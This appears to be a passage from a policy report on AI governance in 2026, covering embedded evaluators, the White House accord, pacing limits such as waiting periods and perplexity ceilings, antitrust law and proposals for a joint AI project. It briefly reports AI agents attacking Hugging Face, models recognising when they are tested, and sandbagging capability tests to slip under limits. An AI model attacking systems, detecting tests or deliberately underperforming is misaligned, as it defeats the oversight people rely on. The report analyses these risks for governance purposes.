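METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the evaluation teams' members and chooses whom they can speak to. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall far short of Altman's promise.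 The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

Apollo's terms show how a company can limit a report without vetoing it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that something was missing, but a warning from a single employee without supporting documents might never reach them.

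Financial ties to a company can also make an evaluator less independent. METR accepts no payment from the companies for its evaluations, though they give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by Faculty, which is part of Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company has some reason to be tactful, because the company chooses whether to invite it back.

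Investigations need enough people as well as good access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct. Under the published terms, METR and the other evaluators cannot stop a training run or a release, so they have to persuade managers, directors or the public. They have some influence. After reviewing a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. But METR published that review in May, about three months after the model it covered, Claude Opus 4.6, went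 on sale. An evaluator that finds a danger during training needs to be able to alert the board the same day.

### The White House accord and legal duties

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models and keeps them from breaking into other systems; an internal team checks that these controls work; an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again; and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

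The signatories made no legally enforceable commitment, though President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended without signing, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* noted. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so two companies could both claim compliance after very different examinations. OpenAI's four agreements may well satisfy the accord while falling short of what Altman promised. At Meta, the independent committee would consist of directors whom Zuckerberg can replace.

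A company can still face legal consequences if it misleads people about keeping a public promise. California's suit alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing, in breach of the state's unfair competition law, and that its conduct was a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and no court has yet ruled. The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of the roughly 80 incidents OpenAI disclosed as one violation by each of its two organisations, the total would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for such a company. A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models would matter far more. But suits over broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less.

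SB 53 avoids some of this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Lawfare. Under SB 53, a developer may still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It must explain how it uses outside evaluators but does not have to hire any. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

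An audit law can also fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly outside bias audits of them. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18, though many of the others may not have used such tools. Frontier developers are few enough for a regulator to name them all, so this weakness would be easy to avoid. The regulator would still need the power to act on a bad result. The Decoder reports that Amodei now wants compulsory outside testing and a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model, with aircraft certification as his example.

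## Can rival AI companies agree to slow down?

Rules inside one company can restrain its leaders, but a company that slows down alone still loses ground to its rivals. If all the companies slowed down together and kept their word, none would lose ground this way. Their agreement would have to specify what they limit, how they measure it, who checks, what happens after a breach and when the limit ends.

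Anthropic's delay of its next model limits only the start of pretraining. The company faces no set penalty for starting early, and it decides for itself when it has made enough progress to continue. A rival considering whether to wait as well would want firmer terms.

### The staff statement

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. An early copy has 1,171 signatures and a later one 1,386. Senior leaders signed it too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement warns that AI capabilities may soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow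 down yet.

This modest request attracted people with different aims. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, expects enormous benefits from the coming "intelligence explosion" and wants tools for pacing the riskiest capabilities. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, in a comment added to the later copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, says that pacing will work only if it is international and warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse". A voluntary scheme among a few American companies would be the quickest to set up, but it would not be international, as Sutskever thinks it must be.

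### Amodei's September essay

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei argued that companies must slow down because AI systems were starting to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even one or two extra years to work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

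He proposed three steps. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, which it can do without anyone else's consent. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the plan within hours. These endorsements committed them to little. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right," while Altman backed pacing in general but promised only the evaluators.

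Hassabis has also proposed a standards body. It could set the same tests for every company, which the White House accord does not do. Its value would depend on whether it could act against a company that failed them.

### What could the companies limit?

Amodei suggested several things that companies could limit, including training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and the use of AI to improve AI. OpenAI later proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text. A developer could try to get around any of these limits.

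| Limit | What an inspector would check | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips and running time | Split one training run into several smaller ones |
| Capability | Results on agreed tests | Make little effort to bring out the model's abilities |
| Pretraining performance | Prediction errors on agreed text | Stop just short of the limit and improve the model by other means |
| Waiting period | Dates and usage logs | Call the new model an update, or use it before its training officially ends |

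Compute is the easiest to count, because large training runs need large data centres. But it is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow results that originally needed eight times as much compute.

Capability tests measure danger more directly. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to obtain agreed alignment certificates before developing it further. Such a rule covers only the abilities that someone thought to test. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes a low score less reassuring.

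### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as a measure that does not require anyone to guess which abilities will matter. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln q over a long text, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions, and a model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1 would score 0.

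In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published models' scores for predicting text from the company's own codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a 37% probability. A newer model began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%, but does not know what they will be.

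Pachocki suggests that all developers stop at an agreed score until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring their models. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He specifies what is limited, how to measure it and when the limit ends, but not who checks compliance or what happens to a company that exceeds the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

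The measure misses everything that happens after pretraining. Pachocki admits that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scores little better than GPT-4 on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years of progress separate them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

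Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, as Microsoft's head of AI objected. Suppose two models predict text equally well, each with an average error of 0.2 per character. If one company's tokens are four characters long and the other's are five, the models score 0.8 and 1.0, and the second seems much further from the limit. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this. Agreeing on a test text is harder, since no company wants to give rivals its private code, and public text may already be in some models' training data. Companies would also gain from doing badly on the test under a limit, so a developer could leave anything resembling it out of the training data.

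The score still has some use despite these faults. An evaluator who saw both the perplexity and the capability test results would notice a model that predicted text unusually well but did suspiciously badly at everything else. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking for himself, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute alone because it reflects efficiency gains.

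### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which turned from agreements between companies to legislation. Earlier in the year Amodei had argued that the law should go beyond the transparency rules he had supported in California, New York and Illinois. He now set out five principles, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe:

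- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if it found the risk unacceptable.
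- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A new frontier model could not help to build more capable models until a waiting period of 60 to 90 days had passed.
- **Pacing.** The government could stop a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that individual states may exceed. thezvi quotes him as saying that a company that obeys them should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. The fifth principle comes closest to a general limit on pace, but its effect depends on thresholds that he left open.

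### Fourteen days or ninety?

The waiting period is the most precise of the five, and Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of it. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps design the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that his proposal would let a qualified agency extend the period.

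A simple example shows what the rod does. Suppose a developer has just finished a model that can build its successor in 120 days, and each successor builds the next in half the time its predecessor needed. The successors are finished on days 120, 180, 210, 225 and so on, with the tenth on about day 240. The table shows when the tenth would arrive under different waiting periods.

| Waiting period | If all capability research stops during each wait | If older models carry on the research |
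|---|---|---|
| None | Day 240 | Day 240 |
| 14 days | Day 380 | Day 291 |
| 60 days | Day 840 | Day 413 |
| 90 days | Day 1,140 | Day 476 |

In the middle column, no generation can take less time than the waiting period, so a 60-day wait allows at most six new models a year, however capable the models become. But Amodei's proposal, like Anthropic's own rule, restricts only the new model. Older models that have completed their waiting period can keep working, which makes the last column more realistic. In that column, the 14-day rule delays the first successor by only a week, because the older model does half the work the new one would have done during the wait. With a 60-day wait, the fifth successor arrives on day 360 and the next five follow within 53 days, so the waiting period slows the acceleration but doesn't cap it.

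Real progress will not follow such a neat pattern, because experiments need chips and time, and a better model cannot always reduce how much they need. Still, the example suggests that lawmakers should consider both how long the wait lasts and what older models may do during it.

The companies would also have to decide what counts as research on future models. Anthropic exempts safety work, but a tool written for a safety experiment may also speed up other training. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, so an inspector would have to separate much permitted work from forbidden work.

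Competition probably explains much of the difference between 14 days and 90. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days after every model could lose its whole lead if its rivals did not wait, whereas a law would delay them all. Two weeks is very little time for outsiders to study a model, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time.

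### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they treat some kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose. According to Holland & Knight, a court could regard an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal.

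The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, claiming that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. An AI company could reply that it and its rivals are competing to build the hazard itself, while the engineers were competing only for contracts, but no court has yet considered that reply.

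Companies may cooperate in many other ways. They can share technical information about attacks, following guidance that American officials published in 2014. They can also carry out safety research together, and if they notify the authorities of a joint research venture, a 1993 law reduces the damages they risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the 2014 guidance does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and state whether it intends to object, but its statement does not prevent private lawsuits.

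One such lawsuit was filed within days of Amodei's first essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and chief executives who separately say that everyone should slow down have not necessarily made one.

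Amodei and Altman disagreed about a waiver, but both have a point because only some kinds of cooperation are legally doubtful. Amodei wanted government mediation or a waiver for joint limits on pace, which do raise legal doubts. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver for that, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Existing law allows the companies to exchange warnings, compare tests and admit evaluators, and each can pause by itself. Lehane's argument does not extend to a shared ceiling like the one Pachocki proposed two months later.

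Current and former American competition officials mostly doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which made a product more harmful, pacing AI development is meant to make the product safer. Article 101 does allow agreements that improve products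 or promote progress, if consumers share the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and competition survives. But companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify. An American exemption would not protect them in Europe, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they cannot ask anyone there for a waiver, although the Commission can offer informal guidance.

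A law that requires every developer to wait 60 days avoids most of these difficulties, because no company has to promise anything to a rival. American companies are allowed to lobby for such a law together. A law also deals better with breaches, because courts do not enforce contracts that illegally restrain trade. A company could abandon a private pact at any time, and the others could respond only by racing again.

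### Would incumbents benefit?

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies had similar worries. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, claims that the likely auditors have such close ties to Anthropic that the company's associates would end up controlling its competitors.

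Fixed costs give this objection some force. If testing, evaluators and lawyers cost $50 million a year, they would take up 0.1% of annual revenue at a company with $50 billion and 10% at one with $500 million. Exempting small companies, as California and New York do, helps a challenger until it outgrows the exemption. The government could also pay for the tests and refuse to license an evaluator that depends on one of the companies.

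The kind of limit affects whether challengers can catch up with the leader. Suppose the leader trains its models with 100 units of compute and a challenger uses 25. If both are capped at 100, the challenger can catch up. If each company may instead double its own compute every year, the leader can stay four times ahead while the rule lasts. A company that argued for the second rule would deserve more suspicion than one that argued for the first.

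Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, raised a different objection on the day Amodei's second essay appeared. He called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, since Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could shut it down. This is a little unfair, because Amodei would require officials to follow a defined administrative process to block a model. But they can still misjudge a model, and they may come to depend on the companies for information and future jobs.

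The earlier example of five well-meaning developers gives a rough idea of how much a fallible regulator would help. If any of the five may act alone, a moderately harmful step goes ahead in 57.8% of cases. If one equally fallible regulator must also approve it, and its errors are independent of theirs, that falls to 9.2%. The same requirement reduces how often an equally beneficial step goes ahead, from almost all cases to 84.1%. A regulator that relied on the developers' own evidence would stop fewer harmful steps. To limit the harm from mistaken refusals, the law could make each refusal expire unless the regulator renews it with fresh evidence.

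### Is pacing too weak?

Others think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* cites AI safety experts who argue his proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote on the evening the second essay appeared.

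Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The main disagreement is over whether companies can build it safely. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence would see little value in a rule that delays it by 90 days at a time. thezvi, for example, supports much of the proposed legislation but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

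The two positions are closer in principle than they sound. Under Amodei's fifth principle, a government could refuse to let anyone train a more capable model until safeguards caught up, and if they never did, the refusal would amount to a ban. A ban would also need much of what a pacing agreement needs, including a definition of superintelligence, a way to measure how near a model is to it, and inspectors. The practical difference is the burden of proof, since a ban stays in force until its opponents persuade lawmakers to lift it, while a waiting period ends by itself unless an agency finds a reason to extend it.

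On the same day, OpenAI moved some way towards the critics' position. In an essay credited to Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company, it proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that even a perfectly aligned system could escape people's control if it were far beyond their understanding. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, and promises to keep publishing its perplexity scores.

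### Agreements and endorsements by December 2026

By early December, the companies had endorsed far more than they had agreed to. In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, but no joint limit followed.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI had signed contracts, each on its own terms |
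| White House accord | Six companies had signed; it sets no limit on pace and nobody can enforce it |
| Waiting period | Anthropic alone had adopted one, of 14 days |
| Limit based on perplexity | OpenAI had proposed it; no other developer had publicly agreed |
| Progress tied to safeguards | Amodei and OpenAI both supported the idea; they had no common threshold |

The entry on perplexity follows The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, which found no report of another company's agreement.

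The narrowest measure in Congress had the best prospects. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. By mid-September, according to a source quoted by Bloomberg, lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The exemption would make it legally safer for companies to share warnings, but would not allow them to agree on the pace of development.

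Two broader efforts were under way in September. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had proposed a federal framework for AI, which OpenAI supported. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require safeguards for advanced models and give the government a role in testing them. Both efforts overlap more with Amodei's first two principles than with his speed limit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. President Trump, who could veto any bill, had promised never to "stifle" AI. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced.

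## Would one joint project take fewer risks than several rivals?

A joint project would replace rival AI projects with a single one, owned or overseen by several companies or countries. Under a pacing agreement, the rivals stay separate but wait for one another. Supporters of a joint project hope that it would end the race among its members and that people would gamble on dangerous systems less often.

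### Five gambles or one

Suppose five projects each build a powerful AI, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If the five merge and build a single AI with the same 2% risk, the chance falls to 2%. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this effect doesn't require anyone to misjudge anything. The combined risk is still 9.6% if all five developers know that each project's risk is exactly 2% and think it worth taking.

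The saving depends on what the joint project does and on how its rivals would have failed.

| Case | Five rivals | One joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2%, one step each | 9.6% | 2% |
| Half of each project's risk comes from an error they all share | 5.9% | 2% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared error | 2% | 2% |
| The joint project takes five separate steps | 9.6% | 9.6% |
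| The joint project takes one step that is five times as risky | 9.6% | 10% |

A merger therefore helps only if it reduces the number of dangerous steps, but a joint project with everyone's chips and engineers could take larger ones. It would also have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its mistakes. If the rivals' risks are independent, merging still lowers the total risk unless these changes make the joint project nearly five times as dangerous as each rival was. If half of each rival's risk comes from shared errors, the limit is about three times. Merging could also reduce risk by easing the pressure to race. If competition had doubled each rival's risk from 1% to 2%, the joint project might face only 1%.

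If each project carries an independent 2% risk, the combined risk is about 10% with five projects, 4% with two and 2% with one. Going from five projects to two would therefore achieve about three-quarters of the risk reduction of a full merger, while leaving two rivals to check each other.

The calculation also assumes that one bad system is enough to cause a disaster and that good ones can't prevent it. That is plausible for an engineered pandemic, which is easier to start than to stop. For other dangers, a well-behaved AI from one developer might help contain a badly behaved one from another. Five projects also make five attempts at solving the safety problem. If each had an independent 20% chance of finding a reliable method and shared what it found, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. But a joint project could run five research teams of its own, and competing companies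 may keep a valuable method to themselves.

### MacAskill's international project

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes such a project in enough detail to test. He models it on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States dominated at first, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. He presents it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

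Nine countries would found the project. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work, and members would agree not to train models above a certain size elsewhere without the project's approval.

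Voting power would depend on share ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% in total. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that respect the project's limits, whether or not they join, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but could not vote.

If countries held all the shares, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's main proposal also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty does not.

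| Decision | Who can approve it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major, in the main proposal | Two-thirds of the votes, including six founders | The United States; any four founders; countries with more than a third of the votes |
| Major, in the draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | The United States; countries with more than a third of the votes |

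The omission matters a great deal to the smaller founders. Under the main proposal, four of them could stop a deployment they thought reckless. Under the draft treaty, all eight could object and still lose, because together they have only 15 of the 100 votes. If all nine founders agree, they have 67 votes, just enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

Selling non-voting shares to companies could let the United States make even major decisions alone. If companies bought all of the 23% on offer, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes. The American 52 would then be 67.5% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions under the draft treaty. The same would be true at the beginning, before anyone had bought the shares on offer. MacAskill could prevent this by restoring the founders' condition or by counting non-voting shares in the total.

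### Who could start a training run?

The treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the values the AI may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. It does not include starting or stopping a training run. A simple majority settles any decision not on the list, so the United States could start a run, or keep one going, against the wishes of every other member.

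The other members would have some indirect influence. Development must follow a "responsible scaling policy" approved by a two-thirds vote, and the policy could require another two-thirds vote before each large training run. But if the policy only listed tests that a model must pass, a simple majority would presumably decide whether the model had passed. A simple majority also decides whether the project approves large runs elsewhere. An American government could therefore let a favoured company train a rival model, as long as the company accepted checks to ensure that the model could not automate much AI research.

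Three decisions put outsiders at risk: training a model, using it internally and releasing it. The treaty clearly provides for shared control only over release. Whether it also does so for internal use depends on what "deploy" covers. This is a serious gap in a project meant to reduce risk-taking, because the incidents of 2026 involved models that developers were still training or testing.

MacAskill would give the United States so much control because American companies lead the field and the US government is unlikely to join a project that other countries could use to stop it. He also wants the project to pay for training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring powerful AI sooner, because it could give the project a big enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage. His argument depends on that slowdown, but his plan makes only the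 larger training runs certain. Slowing down later would require the consent of the American government of the day.

### Safeguards inside a central project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) pays more attention to the start of training. She imagines a project directly controlled by the US government, without taking a position on whether it should exist, and asks how warnings would reach someone with the power to act on them.

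Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list of dangerous capabilities. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take the dispute to a panel anonymously by having someone else present their case.

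Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one designated person, who would have no contact with the model and so could not be influenced by it. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, with the board making the final decision. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. This arrangement avoids much of the usual trouble with vetoes, because a mistaken or malicious halt might delay training by only an hour.

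Restarting, or moving on to the next stage, would be harder. The teams would have to present a safety case to the board before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use and before giving the model access to new systems or data. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model, and concludes that a project following these rules would probably have to pause.

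Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a civilian board of technical experts, with binding authority from an act of Congress. She models it partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must answer that board's recommendations but may reject them, whereas the AI board could forbid a training run. The AI board would judge only technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to elected leaders, although she concedes that fear of a foreign rival could still affect which risks the board considers acceptable.

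A single project would have less excuse for weakening its safety thresholds. A company can point to a less careful competitor, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a project without domestic rivals could point only to foreign ones. Its safeguards would still depend on the government that wanted the AI built. Adding the checkpoint before pretraining to MacAskill's list of major decisions would give other countries a say too, but it would make the treaty less attractive to the US government, which is probably the hardest trade-off in his proposal.

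### Too much power in one place

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that centralising Western development is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the judgement very uncertain. With several developers, a government or company that misused its AI would face others with similar systems. A single project could keep its best models for itself. It might also be easier for someone to secretly train those models to obey one person, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice.

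The danger would be greatest if the project worked closely with one government. Such an effort may have little oversight. Even Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died and he became president.

In the earlier calculation, merging five projects into one reduced the chance of disaster by 7.6 percentage points. For someone who considers a permanent dictatorship as bad as the disaster, the merger does more harm than good if it raises the chance of dictatorship by more than that. The limit rises to about 15 points for someone who considers dictatorship half as bad. Nobody can estimate either risk precisely enough to settle the matter, and Forethought warns against being confident that centralising would be good.

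One reply is to divide power within the project. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that this would be as reliable as competition between developers, because a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly would share its technology only as long as the policy lasted. It also asks what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

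MacAskill proposes physical controls. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights, if that is technically possible, and divide them among the founders so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. The draft treaty keeps the division of computing power but includes neither the switches nor the encryption. Splitting the weights also would not prevent a dangerous training run, because the weights must exist before anyone can divide them.

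Shutdown switches would need careful rules. If each of the nine founders could use one alone, and each had an independent 5% chance per year of doing so needlessly, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 37% a year. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version in which data centres keep running only while enough countries send a coded message. If six of the nine had to withhold the message to stop them, a needless shutdown would be very unlikely, but a quick response to a danger that only two or three countries had recognised would be very unlikely too.

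### Delay and theft

A project backed by several governments would probably be slower than a company. Officials can be slow to fix a fault or understand a warning, though people who think AI is advancing too quickly may see the slower pace as an advantage. MacAskill lists incompetence that leads to an AI takeover among the possible downsides. His remedies are to leave the technical work to companies and let the United States settle most questions without negotiation, but the second gives up much of the shared control that was the reason for the project.

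A slow project might also lose its lead. Pooling Western chips would at first extend the United States' lead over China, which could give it more time to pause, but Forethought points out that China might centralise its own efforts in response. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to explain why it had stopped.

A merger leaves thieves with only one target but makes it more valuable. If a foreign intelligence service has an independent 10% chance of stealing the weights from each of five companies, it has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. One project would be safer unless its size attracted attacks so determined that their chance of success exceeded 41%. It would probably also be better protected, since governments know more than companies about stopping foreign spies. But governments could share that knowledge with several companies without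 merging them.

International staffing makes secrecy harder. Bostrom raises this objection to a "CERN for AGI", named after the European physics laboratory, which employs people from many countries. A physicist who takes results home does little harm, but a stolen AI model could be dangerous. MacAskill's choice of the Five Eyes countries as founders partly addresses this problem, because they already share secret intelligence. Admitting China would make the project more representative, but it would also make secrets harder to keep.

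### Open global investment

Bostrom would rather change who owns AI companies than create a new international body. In his model, "open global investment", one or more companies develop AI under government regulation and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. The host government promises not to seize the companies. He does not say whether one company or several would be better. He argues that his model would be quicker to set up than a treaty because stock markets and company law already exist.

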